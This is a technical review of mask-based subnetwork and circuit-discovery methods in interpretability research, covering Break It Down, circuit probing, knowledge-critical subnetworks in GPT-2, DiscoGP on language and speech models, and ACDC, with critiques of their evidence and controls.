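In one task, each image contains two shapes, and the rule requires one shape to be both inside the other and touching it. The network sees four images, three of which follow the rule, and has to pick the one that doesn't. It converts each image into a list of numbers, compares every pair of lists, and picks the image least similar to the rest. Random guessing is correct 25% of the time.

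The table shows how each of the four possible types of image is used when the network learns the joint rule, when the mask for "inside" is trained, and in the two tests that follow.

| Image | Joint rule | Mask for "inside" | Inside test | Contact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inside, touching | normal | normal | normal | normal |
| outside, touching | odd | odd | odd | not used |
| inside, not touching | odd | normal | not used | odd |
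| outside, not touching | odd | odd | not used | not used |

A subnetwork that detects only "inside" should pass the inside test, where one image has its shapes side by side. In the contact test all four images have one shape inside the other, so this subnetwork can only guess. That gives two predictions for a network that checks the conditions separately:

- with the mask for "inside", accuracy is higher on the inside test than on the contact test
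- with the inverted mask, accuracy is lower on the inside test than on the contact test

Perfect separation would give differences of +75 and −75 percentage points. A network that had only memorized what "inside and touching" looks like as a whole should show no difference.

The first prediction is a much weaker test than the second. The three normal images in the mask's training data can differ in contact, so the loss rewards a subnetwork for ignoring contact, whether or not the original network ignored it. The task is also new to the frozen network, which had learned to treat "inside, not touching" as odd. Csordás and colleagues avoided this problem by always training masks on part of the original data.

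### Networks and settings

Lepori and colleagues used three visual rules: Inside-Contact, Number-Contact and Inside-Number, where "number" means that an image contains the same number of shapes as the other normal images. They trained ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50 on all three. They left out a Vision Transformer (ViT) because none of the 16 configurations they tried reached the required 90% accuracy on any rule. The best reached 86%, on Number-Contact.

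The language experiments used BERT-Small, a four-layer version of BERT, with sentences instead of images. In one task, the normal sentences have a singular subject and a singular verb, and in the odd one either the subject or the verb is plural. One mask has to detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and the other does the same for the verb. A second task uses the same setup for reflexive pronouns such as "herself" and the nouns they refer to. Both tasks also have a plural version.

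They trained three networks for each rule from different random seeds, and used continuous sparsification to train three masks per network for each condition. They left out dropout because it makes a network more robust to losing a subnetwork, and weight decay because mask training applies its own sparsity penalty. All the networks learned their rule almost perfectly except one ResNet50, which reached only 75.9% on Inside-Contact.

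The researchers chose the mask settings in a way that favours their hypothesis. For every network and condition, they tried 24 combinations of learning rate, starting logit and first masked layer. Among the settings whose mask reached 90% on its own condition, they picked the one whose *inverted* mask came closest to the second prediction on validation data. They then trained the final masks with those settings and measured them on separate test data, so the results aren't just lucky runs. But the conditions may look more separable under these settings than they would with a typical mask.

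### Results by task

The first prediction held in all 16 combinations of network type and condition, and the second held clearly in eight. *Break It Down* plots the accuracy differences but tabulates only test statistics, which measure the strength of the evidence for a difference, not the size of the difference. The table gives these statistics for the inverted masks. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level.

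| Rule | Condition removed | ResNet50 or BERT-Small | Wide ResNet50 | ResNet50 or BERT-Small, compared with untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside-Contact | inside | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| | contact | 0.9 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| Inside-Number | inside | 29.2 | 3.0 | 29.2 |
| | number | 21.7 | 2.5 | 49.0 |
| Number-Contact | contact | 40.3 | 297.0 | 57.5 |
| | number | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Subject and verb | subject | 14.7 | – | 19.2 |
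| | verb | 1.7 | – | 70.1 |
| Pronoun and noun | pronoun | 5.6 | – | 122.6 |
| | noun | 17.8 | – | 17.9 |

These statistics probably overstate the evidence. They account for the dependence between masks from the same network, but each visual rule has only three networks per architecture, and the method tends to underestimate uncertainty with so few groups. The borderline values of 4.5 and 5.6 are therefore weak evidence.

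Inside-Number in ResNet50 is the clearest visual case, because removing either condition's weights hurt that condition more than the other. For Number-Contact, removing the contact weights hurt contact more than number, but removing the number weights had no selective effect. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the network computes contact in a small, modular subnetwork and number in a more diffuse one.

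The sizes of the masks don't fit this explanation well. In two of the three ResNet50s, the contact masks kept between 31% and 42% of the weights they covered, while the number masks kept less than 3%. The contact masks were also much larger than the number masks in all three Wide ResNets. Perhaps the number masks were so small that removing their weights left plenty of others that could still detect number. The network would then still do well on both tests, which would give a difference near zero, but so would failing both tests.

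Spare weights may not fully explain this, though. Lepori and colleagues got very similar results when they pruned the three ResNet50s before repeating the Number-Contact analysis.

### The same masks on untrained networks

Lepori and colleagues repeated the mask training on networks with random weights. The search again found subnetworks that did better on their own condition than on the other. For ResNet50, the accuracy differences under the masks did not differ significantly from those in trained networks for any of the six conditions. So for images, confirming the first prediction gives almost no evidence about what the network learned in training.

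The inverted masks did distinguish trained from untrained networks in many cases. An untrained ResNet50 performed at chance on both tests after a subnetwork was removed. In untrained BERT-Small, what remained often did better on the condition whose subnetwork had been removed, the reverse of the prediction. Three ResNet50 results were indistinguishable from those of a random network: both conditions of Inside-Contact, and number in Number-Contact. The other three ResNet50 results and all four language results differed significantly.

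This control has two weaknesses. The untrained networks used the mask settings that had worked best on the trained ones, so only the trained networks benefited from the search over 24 combinations. The untrained networks also never learned the joint rule, so removing weights from them can't show how much general damage this does to a network that has learned it. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights from the trained network would measure that damage, but *Break It Down* reports no such comparison.

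### Overlap within and between conditions

For one ResNet50 trained on Inside-Number, Lepori and colleagues compared all six masks layer by layer. The three masks for "inside" were nearly identical, with an IoU of 0.96 to 0.99 in every layer, but the three for "number" overlapped much less, with an IoU of 0.13 to 0.52. They then compared the weights shared by all three "inside" masks with the weights shared by all three "number" masks. The IoU between these two sets was 0.03 to 0.12 in the convolutional layers and 0.24 to 0.32 in the two final layers.

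They point out that the overlap between conditions was lower than the overlap within either condition in every layer. Part of that gap comes from the sizes of the sets being compared. The "inside" masks kept about 27% of the weights and the "number" masks about 15%. Because the "number" masks disagreed so much, the weights they all kept make up perhaps 5% of a typical convolutional layer. With sets of 27% and 5%, the IoU can't exceed about 0.19, and unrelated sets would have an IoU of about 0.04. The observed values in those layers are close to chance, which still supports separate weights there. The final layers, which both conditions feed into, share more.

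However, low overlap does not show that two subnetworks do different things. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained masks over the connections between GPT-2's components to find circuits that complete a sentence with the right name. After finding one circuit, they trained a second mask with an extra penalty for using the same connections. Both circuits got every example right. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, an IoU of 4.1%. Two random circuits of those sizes would have an IoU of about 2%.

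Inverting either mask, which removes its circuit and keeps the rest of the network, reduced accuracy to about 46%, roughly the level of guessing between the two names. But removing the first circuit leaves 93% of the connections in the second, which can do the task alone when intact. The missing 96 connections may be critical, or the rest of the network may interfere. The loss also included a completeness term, which rewards a mask if the remaining network fails. Whatever the reason, this failure doesn't show that the removed circuit is the only one capable of the task.

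The masks for "inside" and "number" diverged without the overlap penalty that Chen and colleagues needed to get such different circuits. The masks for "inside" were also nearly identical to one another, so random choices between copies are unlikely to explain the separation. This evidence is weaker for "number", because its masks differed a good deal from one another.

### The effect of pretraining

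Lepori and colleagues also repeated the experiment with pretrained networks, starting BERT-Small from its published weights. Across the language tasks, the inverted masks separated the conditions more consistently than in networks trained from scratch, and results varied less between random seeds. The masks were often far sparser. For the verb in the singular task, they kept at most 1% of the weights, compared with 7–27% in the networks trained from scratch. Inverting a sparser mask removes fewer weights and so does less general damage, which could account for some of the cleaner separation. Two of the three pretrained networks failed to learn the singular pronoun task, scoring 65.5% and 63.5%.

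Pretraining had no clear effect on the image tasks. However, the two kinds of pretraining were hardly comparable, because BERT-Small had learned from a large body of ordinary text, while ResNet50 had learned only to match altered copies of images from the same three tasks. A network pretrained on varied photographs might behave like BERT-Small.

### Separate parts without reuse

Csordás and colleagues concluded in 2021 that networks don't combine shared parts flexibly enough to generalize to every new combination. Lepori and colleagues object that this work never looked for a subnetwork that performs a specific step. On SCAN, for example, nobody trained a mask for a general "repeat" operation that turns "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. The objection is fair, because a mask trained on part of SCAN can fail on the rest for reasons unrelated to "repeat".

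But the two findings concern different questions. Each network in *Break It Down* learned only one rule, so it needed each condition in only one context. The "inside" detectors for Inside-Contact and Inside-Number were in different networks, so the experiment could not have revealed reuse. If a single network learned both rules with two separate "inside" detectors, masks would separate "inside" from "contact" on the first rule and from "number" on the second, although the network reused nothing. The arithmetic networks of 2021 already had a similar combination. One had partly separate weights for addition and multiplication, and another had largely separate adders for two pairs of numbers.

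To test for reuse, one could train a single network on the rules Inside-Contact and Inside-Number, then train a mask for "inside" on Inside-Contact examples and test the mask on Inside-Number. A mask for "repeat" should likewise be trained on some verbs and tested on others, because a mask trained on every verb could select separate weights for "walk twice", "run twice" and "jump twice".

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a Transformer with about 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols. They then trained a mask for each of ten operations, including "copy", "repeat" (output the string twice) and "echo" (repeat the string's last symbol). These masks cover the outputs of neurons instead of weights, and replace a removed output with its average value on the task.

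The subnetwork for "repeat" also copied correctly 90% of the time, and the one for "copy", the smallest of the ten, lay largely inside several others. Both results would be expected if "repeat" used the copying machinery. But the "copy" subnetwork couldn't repeat, and overlap was a poor predictor of what a subnetwork could do. The subnetworks for "reverse", "swap" and "shift" overlapped more than most pairs, with an IoU of 0.36 to 0.42, but did worse on each other's tasks than many pairs with less overlap.

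Mondorf and colleagues also merged pairs of masks by keeping every neuron that either mask kept. Neither the "repeat" nor the "reverse" subnetwork could perform "echo", but the merged subnetwork did so with 78% accuracy. This suggests some modularity, although the merged mask might have succeeded partly because it kept more of a network that could already perform "echo". A useful comparison would be a mask of the same size whose extra neurons were chosen at random.

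### Circuit probing

*Break It Down* trains a mask to make the network give the right final answer for one condition. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, also from 2023 and by the same three researchers, trains masks on an intermediate result instead. The experimenter proposes a variable the network might compute on the way to the answer, such as $a^2$ in a network that computes $a^2 - b^2$. They then train a mask over the neurons of one attention or feedforward block to find a subnetwork whose outputs form groups according to that variable.

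Let $v_i$ be the block's output for example $i$ and $y_i$ the value of the variable. Apart from the sparsity penalty, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \frac{\sum_{j \ne i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{\cos(v_i, v_j)}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{\cos(v_i, v_k)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples in the batch and the cosine measures how closely two outputs point in the same direction. The fraction is large when outputs with the same value are more alike than outputs with different values. After training, Lepori and colleagues store one example output for each value and classify new outputs by the nearest stored one. High accuracy is evidence that the block can compute the variable. They then invert the mask in that block and check whether the whole network still gives the right answers.

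The first test used a one-layer Transformer that computes $a^2 - b^2$ modulo 113. The model could square both numbers and subtract, or compute $(a+b)(a-b)$, which gives the same result. In the attention block, circuit probing classified $a^2$ and $-b^2$ with 99% accuracy, but $a+b$ and $a-b$ with 1%. For $a+b$ and $a-b$, the penalty removed every neuron from the mask.

Inverting the masks for the squares reduced the network's accuracy from 100% to about 1%. But those masks had kept 53% of the parameters, so the drop alone is weak evidence. Two other tests are more convincing. When Lepori and colleagues changed the network's internal activity to represent a different value of $a^2$ or $-b^2$, its answer changed to match 98–99% of the time. The network also learned to compute $a^2$ faster than a new network did, but learned $a+b$ more slowly.

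The second experiment examined reuse by training one network on two tasks that both depend on $a$ modulo 29. The first also depends on $b$ modulo 31, and the second on $c$ modulo 23. The table gives the network's accuracy in percent after each subnetwork is removed.

| Removed subnetwork | Found on | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ modulo 29 (shared) | task 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
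| $b$ modulo 31 | task 1 | 3.2 | 28.1 |
| $a$ modulo 29 (shared) | task 2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| $c$ modulo 23 | task 2 | 48 | 4.8 |

A subnetwork for the shared variable was necessary for both tasks, even when the mask was trained on only one of them. This is better evidence of reuse than the double-addition experiment gave, but reuse was also easier here because the number $a$ always enters at the same position, so the network doesn't have to route it to a shared mechanism. The result therefore fits the view of Csordás and colleagues that sharing depends heavily on where the inputs arrive.

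The other two variables are only partly separated, with accuracy of 28% and 48% on the task that didn't need them. Lepori and colleagues also limited the removal to one of the attention block's weight matrices, after finding that the two subnetworks overlapped almost completely in the other.

A third network, trained to compute $a^2 + b$ modulo 113, shows that inverted masks can mislead. This network does not need $b^2$, and circuit probing classified $b^2$ with only 54.9% accuracy. An accuracy of about 50% would be expected if the block only recognized the input number, because two numbers usually have the same square modulo 113 and one of them supplies the stored example. Yet removing the subnetwork selected for $b^2$ destroyed the network's performance, just as removing the one for $a^2$ did. That result would have wrongly suggested that the network depends on $b^2$. Lepori and colleagues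 rightly disregard it, because the mask had failed to find the variable in the first place.

The same network memorized its training examples long before it became accurate on new ones. The accuracy of circuit probing for $a^2$ rose gradually and passed 90% before 10,000 passes over the data, while the network reached near-perfect accuracy on new examples only at about 17,500 passes. An ordinary linear classifier found $a^2$ almost from the start, and $b^2$ just as easily, presumably because the input numbers determine both.

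### Subjects and pronouns in GPT-2

Lepori and colleagues then applied circuit probing to two pretrained language models, GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. They looked for the weights that determine whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural when the model predicts "is" or "are". Each sentence also contained a distracting noun, such as "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet". They also looked for the weights that identify the noun a reflexive pronoun refers to.

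In GPT-2 Small, both searches pointed to the attention block in layer 6. Removing either subnetwork made the model much worse at the corresponding choice, including in sentences with two distracting nouns, which were not used to train the mask. Removing the same number of neurons from outside the subnetwork, in five random draws, did no harm, so general damage is an unlikely explanation for the drop. *Break It Down* did not include this control.

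The two subnetworks in layer 6 had very little in common, although both track whether an earlier noun is singular or plural. But there are signs of reuse earlier in processing. Lepori and colleagues trained a mask to detect the number of the *distracting* noun at the position where it appears. Removing that subnetwork from an early feedforward block reduced accuracy in choosing between "is" and "are" almost to chance, even though the correct choice depends on the subject. Removing random subnetworks of the same size had little effect. The same weights therefore seem to be used to detect the number of both nouns. A feedforward block applies the same weights at every position, so here too reusing them requires no routing.

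GPT-2 Medium gave a similar result for pronouns, in layer 7. For subjects and verbs, no single removal caused a substantial drop. Lepori and colleagues suggest that several blocks may compute the subject's number redundantly. They also caution that circuit probing can't yet show that a model does not compute something, so this failed search is inconclusive.

### Naming the part in advance

In all these experiments, a person first decides what to look for, a limit that Lepori and colleagues acknowledge in *Break It Down*. A mask for "inside" can show that some weights detect whether one shape is inside another, but it can't show that the network divides the problem differently, say into "the outlines cross" and "one shape is much smaller". It also treats "inside" as one computation, whereas the network may use one method for circles and another for squares. A mask trained on both shapes would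 keep the weights for both methods and could still pass the two tests in *Break It Down*.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* how easily this kind of mixture goes unnoticed. They build each circuit by selecting connections according to their estimated effect on the answer, averaged over a dataset. They then measure how much of the full model's preference for the right answer the circuit preserves, where 1 means all of it and 0 means no more than with every connection removed.

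The first experiment mixed two tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, addition and recalling which object is in which box. The circuit for addition alone scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. A single circuit from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Only 28% of its connections were in both of the separate circuits, while 15% were only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. A high score is therefore no evidence that a circuit contains just one mechanism.

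They then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They made variants of four tasks, for example by changing the sentence structure or the number of people mentioned, and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Across three models and 136 pairs of variants, both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

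This is good evidence that one task label can cover several computations, but the variants still overlapped. Even in the 7 pairs where neither circuit transferred, the median IoU was 0.45. At that overlap, two circuits of equal size share about 62% of their connections. Many of the one-way failures could occur because both variants use a general mechanism and the harder one needs a few extra parts. The circuit for the easier variant would leave those parts out, much as a mask trained on easy mathematics problems can drop weights that only hard ones need.

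Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by which connections matter for each one before looking for circuits. Their method separated different tasks perfectly without labels. Within tasks, it kept the variants mostly apart in all 7 pairs where neither circuit transferred, but the resulting circuits divided clearly by variant in only 4. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. In these tests, they set the number of groups to the number of known variants, so the method relied on some advance knowledge. Somebody also has to work out what each group has in common.

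The grouping could be adapted to weight masks, but a simpler check would be to train the mask for "inside" on images of circles only and test it on squares. If the mask worked on squares, that would be evidence of a single "inside" detector. If it failed, the result would be ambiguous, as it was on SCAN, because the mask may have dropped weights for recognizing squares. Adding a few squares to its training data would again help resolve the ambiguity.

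## Masks in pretrained language and speech models

A pretrained language model has learned from a huge body of ordinary text, and nobody has a list of the functions it contains, whereas a network trained on one rule with two conditions has two obvious functions to look for. A researcher can pick a function, such as completing "Many girls insulted" with "themselves" instead of "herself", but the model may not handle it as a unit. The model's abilities also depend on one another. It can't state a fact without forming a sentence, so removing the weights for forming sentences will suppress every fact. Training a mask on a large model also takes a lot of memory. For a model with 70 billion weights, the mask logits and the two running averages that Adam keeps for each would take up about 840 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, on top of the model itself.

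### Suppressing chosen facts in GPT-2

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, reversed the usual search by looking for a small set of weights whose removal stops GPT-2 from stating particular facts. They call such a set knowledge-critical. Each fact links two things by a relation, as in "A house is a building", and the model has to supply the last word.

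Their loss has four terms. Let $p$ be the full model's probabilities for the next word, $\tilde p$ those of the model that remains after the removal, and $U$ the uniform distribution, which gives every word in the vocabulary the same probability. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. With $n$ maskable weights,

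$$L = \lambda_1 \underbrace{D(U \,\|\, \tilde p)}_{\text{target facts}} + \lambda_2 \underbrace{D(p \,\|\, \tilde p)}_{\text{other facts}} + \lambda_3 \underbrace{D(p \,\|\, \tilde p)}_{\text{ordinary text}} + \lambda_4\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sigma(l_i)$$

The suppression term pushes the remaining model towards random guessing on the target facts. The two maintenance terms keep its predictions close to the original on other facts and on ordinary text, and the sparsity penalty keeps the number of removed weights small. Training never evaluates the subnetwork by itself, so the method searches for necessary weights, not sufficient ones. The masks use the Gumbel-sigmoid and straight-through estimator from the 2021 arithmetic work.

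Bayazit and colleagues chose ten sets of target facts. Seven came from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and had 11 to 19 facts each. The other three, on fruit, the sun and swimming, came from ConceptNet, a collection of everyday knowledge, and had 36 to 40 facts each. The control facts shared no entities with any target set. The researchers masked only the upper half of the model's layers, because the first layers encode basic linguistic features that the model may need to express any knowledge. They did not mask embeddings or biases, since earlier work had found no advantage in doing so.

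The researchers measured success by perplexity. A model that gives the right word a probability of 1/100 has a perplexity of 100 on that word, so higher perplexity means the model is less confident in the right word. The table gives the change in perplexity for GPT-2 Small, with control facts and text that they held out of mask training.

| Facts | Removed set | Share of maskable weights removed | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
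|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | nothing (perplexity of the full model) | 0% | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| | trained weight mask | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| | random weights | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| | trained neuron mask | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| | random neurons | 4.7% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |
| ConceptNet | nothing (perplexity of the full model) | 0% | 429.0 | 172.3 | 37.7 |
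| | trained weight mask | 0.9% | +636.4 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| | random weights | 0.9% | +21.0 | +14.6 | +1.5 |
| | trained neuron mask | 5.1% | +22,422.0 | +71.9 | +5.4 |
| | random neurons | 5.1% | +110.7 | +70.4 | +11.2 |

Removing random weights slightly worsens performance on everything. The trained weight mask removes just as many weights but damages performance on the target facts far more and leaves the rest almost unchanged, so general damage can't explain the result. Neuron masks are less selective, and damage performance on other facts at least as much as removing random neurons does. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that each neuron is involved in too many facts for a neuron mask to separate them. The weight masks also worked in larger models. On three of the WordNet sets, perplexity rose by 256 in GPT-2 Medium, 5,780 in GPT-2 Large and 536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, with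 negligible change on the controls.

The upper half of GPT-2 Small has about 42 million maskable weights, so at a density of 1.4% the mask removes roughly 600,000 weights to suppress about 14 facts. The suppression is incomplete, since the new perplexity is around 750, compared with about 50,000 for a model that guessed uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary.

A smaller comparison on three sets of facts tested the effect of dropping terms from the loss. The full loss raised perplexity on the target facts by 378 and on other facts by 1.6. Without the term for other facts, the increases were 21,141 and 1,697.5, while perplexity on ordinary text hardly changed. The resulting masks damaged the model's recall of facts in general, which suppressed the target facts very effectively but gives little evidence of where they are stored.

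### Whether the removed weights held the facts

When Bayazit and colleagues repeated the search for the same facts with different random seeds, the weight masks had an IoU of only 3–4%. This is several times the chance level, which is below 1% at these densities, but far below the 93% agreement between repeated masks on small image classifiers. Removing the weights selected by all three runs raised target perplexity by only 7.9, compared with 379 for the weights in a single mask and 1,984 for the weights selected by at least one run.

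One explanation is that each fact depends on very many weights, and removing any sizeable share of them suppresses it. But a mask can also suppress a fact without removing the weights that supply it. Suppose the correct answer, "building", scores 5, while "boat" scores 2, with 6 from one weight and −4 from another. Removing the weight that contributes −4 raises "boat" to 6, so the model stops answering "building" even though all the weights that support it are intact. This example is extreme, because the suppression term favours flat probabilities over a confident wrong answer, but milder versions would lower the loss.

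The target scores in the table use the same facts and wording that trained the mask. Bayazit and colleagues ran a better test with 20 other wordings for each relation. Perplexity on the target facts in three WordNet sets rose by 492, 685 and 916, while perplexity on other facts rose by 3 in one case and fell in the other two. They conclude that the suppression carries over to paraphrases. The effect is much weaker than it looks, though, because GPT-2 Small already had an average perplexity of 3,231 on target facts in the less favourable wordings. An increase of about 700 is roughly a fifth of that, whereas perplexity on these sets more than tripled in the training wording.

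The most convincing test used CommonsenseQA, which consists of multiple-choice questions with five options. Bayazit and colleagues linked 363 test questions to ConceptNet facts, trained a mask to suppress those facts, removed the selected weights, and then trained the model to answer CommonsenseQA questions. When they trained only a new output layer, accuracy on the linked questions was 22.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full model and 20% for guessing. Removing random weights lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points. The mask's loss included no questions of this kind, so the result is evidence that the removed weights mattered for using the facts.

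Accuracy fell less when more of the model could adapt. With LoRA, which trains small additions to the existing weights, removing the selected weights lowered accuracy by 4.0 points, and removing random ones lowered it by 1.8. With full fine-tuning, removing the selected weights lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random ones raised it by 2.4. Either the rest of the model retains some of the knowledge or the training restores it.

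### Masking weights and connections together

A weight mask can remove nearly all of a model's weights and still leave most of its components in use. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) trained weight masks on GPT-2 Small that kept under 4% of the weights but left 73–96% of the attention heads and other components active. Their method, DiscoGP, therefore also masks the connections between components.

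In a Transformer, each component adds its output to a running total, and every later component reads that total. One can therefore treat the input of component $v$ as a sum of separate contributions and give each its own mask entry:

$$\text{input}_v = \sum_{u \text{ before } v} e_{uv}\, \text{output}_u, \qquad e_{uv} \in \{0, 1\}$$

Setting $e_{uv}$ to zero hides the output of $u$ from $v$, while other components can still read it. GPT-2 Small has about 32,500 such connections. DiscoGP trains both kinds of mask with the Gumbel-sigmoid and three loss terms. The faithfulness term rewards the kept part for giving the full model's answer by itself. The sparsity term is the average keep probability. The completeness term applies to the complement, everything the mask leaves out:

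$$L_{\text{complete}} = -\sum_x \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \tilde p(k \mid x)$$

where $K$ is the number of possible answers and $\tilde p$ the complement's probabilities. With two possible answers, a complement that gives each a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 per example, and one that is 99% sure of either answer has a loss of 2.31.

Yu and colleagues compared DiscoGP with weight masks alone and with ACDC, an algorithm that removes connections one at a time and has no completeness term. The tasks were grammatical agreement (choosing "themselves" or "herself"), choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence, and recalling facts such as capital cities. All figures are percentages.

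| Task | Method | Weights kept | Connections kept | Accuracy of the kept part | Accuracy of the complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | weight mask | 3.21 | 100 | 96.5 | 39.0 |
| | ACDC | 100 | 3.02 | 85.2 | 54.6 |
| | DiscoGP | 3.08 | 2.98 | 98.0 | 26.0 |
| Names | weight mask | 1.87 | 100 | 98.4 | 50.0 |
| | ACDC | 100 | 2.45 | 51.6 | 50.6 |
| | DiscoGP | 1.79 | 2.03 | 100 | 49.2 |
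| Facts | weight mask | 3.58 | 100 | 98.2 | 0.68 |
| | ACDC | 100 | 2.55 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| | DiscoGP | 3.25 | 2.09 | 98.5 | 0.31 |

DiscoGP clearly finds small subnetworks that work by themselves. The rest of the model performs badly without them, but this is also true of ACDC's circuits. On the names task, ACDC's circuit and the rest of the model both perform at chance, so poor performance outside a circuit doesn't show that the circuit can do the task.

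The 26% on agreement is also odd, since guessing between two words would give 50%. The completeness term rewards equal probabilities, but accuracy depends only on which word is more probable, so a complement that gives the right word 49% counts as wrong. The complement may also consistently favor the wrong word, which would mean it still has information about the right one. Reporting the probabilities would distinguish these cases.

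Yu and colleagues then compared circuits for different agreement tasks and found an overlap of 15–21% for connections but only 1–6% for weights. They suggest that connections guide the computation while weights store the information each task needs. Supporting this would require repeated runs on a single task. Bayazit and colleagues got an IoU of 3–4% for weight masks trained to suppress the *same* facts, so a similar figure for two different tasks is poor evidence that the tasks use different weights.

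### Evidence that the loss did not build in

DiscoGP's completeness term trains the complement to fail, so that failure isn't independent evidence that the function was located in the removed part. The experiment without control facts illustrates the risk. DiscoGP has no maintenance terms, so its masks can include weights that many tasks need, with only the sparsity penalty to discourage this. The masks will usually have to include some of these weights anyway, because a circuit that runs alone must be able to read its input and produce a word. Removing those weights would break unrelated tasks as well.

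Chen and colleagues, who found two nearly separate circuits for the names task, also ran the search from 20 different random starting points without penalizing overlap. Each circuit had about 990 connections and nearly perfect accuracy, while its complement scored around 46%. Only 20 connections appeared in all 20 circuits, which they take as evidence against a single location. But that is far more overlap than chance would produce, since independent circuits of this size would have practically no connection common to all of them. A set of 11 connections left after intersecting many circuits still scored over 90%, so the searches do seem to find some of the same important connections.

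The final circuit has three connections, which form one path from the input through the first feedforward block and a late attention head to the output. This path alone scored 86.7%. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%, so testing connections one at a time would have missed their importance. Removing one connection already breaks the path, so removing a second must lower accuracy in another way, perhaps because other paths use the same connections.

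Results that the mask was not trained to produce are stronger evidence. Held-out examples show whether the removal works beyond the prompts used to train the mask, and paraphrases show whether it affects a fact or only one way of stating it. Running the complement on other behaviours tests for general damage, provided that no maintenance term covered those behaviours. Yu and colleagues test on held-out examples, but their main results don't include the complement's accuracy on other tasks.

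Removing an equally large random set of weights is a useful but weak baseline because it involves no search. A stricter baseline would train a mask with the same loss on an arbitrary group of facts, say a third each about fruit, the sun and swimming. If that mask could suppress the mixed group as cleanly and with as few weights, success on fruit would not be evidence that the model stores facts about fruit together.

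### DiscoGP on speech models

Wei and colleagues applied DiscoGP to HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, two models that convert recordings into numerical representations. These models don't classify recordings on their own, so researchers add a classification layer. The table compares the test accuracy, in percent, of the full frozen model, the circuit DiscoGP found in it, and a circuit DiscoGP found in a model with random weights.

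| Task | HuBERT, full | HuBERT, circuit | HuBERT, random weights | Wav2Vec 2.0, full | Wav2Vec 2.0, circuit | Wav2Vec 2.0, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels | 79.8 | 89.2 | 77.3 | 55.3 | 85.6 | 74.3 |
| Consonants | 78.2 | 79.4 | 57.4 | 48.1 | 81.2 | 57.6 |
| Keywords | 97.8 | 91.4 | 79.7 | 89.8 | 94.1 | 78.1 |
| Emotions | 63.4 | 63.5 | 58.4 | 59.6 | 64.0 | 58.5 |
| Fake speech | 95 | 96 | 89 | 92 | 88.7 | 89 |

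The circuits kept between 0.6% and 7.6% of the weights and at most 7% of the connections. Wei and colleagues conclude that the circuits reflect computation learned in pretraining, because the random models usually do worse. The gap of over 20 points for consonants supports this conclusion, but there is no gap for fake speech in Wav2Vec 2.0.

Training a mask can also make a model perform well without pretrained weights. On vowels, a masked Wav2Vec 2.0 with random weights scores 74.3%, well above the 55.3% of the full pretrained model with a trained classification layer. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that training masks gives the model some ability to adapt, as fine-tuning does.

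In another test, they replaced the classification layer with a fixed random one, and the circuits stayed about as accurate, reaching 88% on vowels in HuBERT. They infer that the relevant computation is in the pretrained model rather than the classification layer. But a random layer assigns the 15 vowels to arbitrary patterns of activity, so the mask must have changed the model's output to suit that layer. This is again closer to learning the task than to finding a computation the model already had.

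Masking connections also takes a lot of memory. With $B$ layers of $H$ attention heads, the number of connection masks grows in proportion to $H^2B^2$, and HuBERT no longer fit on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Considering fewer connections saves memory, but the version that saved the most reduced HuBERT's accuracy on consonants from 79.4% to 8.3%.

### Subnetwork probing without the probe

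*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC in 2023 and compared it with subnetwork probing, the method Cao, Sanh and Rush had used to train masks on BERT. ACDC starts at the model's output and works backwards. It replaces the signal on each connection with the signal from a corrupted prompt, and permanently removes the connection if this changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. The researchers altered subnetwork probing in three ways to make the comparison fair.

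They dropped the trained output layer, since a language model's own next-word predictions already show whether it can do the task. They replaced the loss on correct labels with the one ACDC uses, either the KL divergence from the full model's predictions or a measure specific to the task. And they applied the mask to the outputs of components instead of weights, mixing normal activity with activity from the corrupted prompt:

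$$a = z\, a_{\text{normal}} + (1 - z)\, a_{\text{corrupted}}$$

At the end of training, each mask value $z$ becomes 0 or 1. Setting $a_{\text{corrupted}}$ to zero gives ordinary removal.

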